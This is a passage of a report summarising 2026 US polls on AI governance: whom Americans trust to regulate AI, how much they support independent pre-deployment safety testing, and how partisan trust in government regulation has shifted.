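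That support could weaken if sharing control had drawbacks. In a poll for Fathom's *AI Governance*, 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence, while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its path. Support for coordination fell further when respondents were told that the country would give up some control over its decisions.

### Whom the public trusts

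The most surprising argument for expert bodies is that, in polls, Americans trust independent experts more than the officials they elect. Fathom promotes independent assessors, so it has an interest in that result, but Navigator Research also found that experts ranked first. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked instead who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, and Gallup asked who should write the rules.

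| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Whom do you trust on AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three do you trust most to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none 17% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say on safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, unsure 35% |
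| Gallup | Who should write the rules? | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |

The wording matters. Technology companies did well when Fathom asked about trust in general, but badly when Navigator asked people to pick the three they trusted most to regulate. "Independent experts" is also a favorable term that doesn't identify anyone, so support might fall once the experts had names, funders and a record of delaying a popular product.

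People seem to want experts to test AI systems more than they want experts to make the final decision. In the Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. Verasight found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These answers fit a body whose experts write and run the tests while an accountable official decides on release.

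Trust in that official may depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI had become more common among Democrats than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. If this reflects the change of president, a body that people saw as part of the White House could gain the trust of one party's supporters and lose that of the other's whenever the presidency changes party.

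Many people haven't yet formed a view of particular cases. In Verasight's poll on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's models were offline, 30% of people trusted the government more to determine whether a model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.
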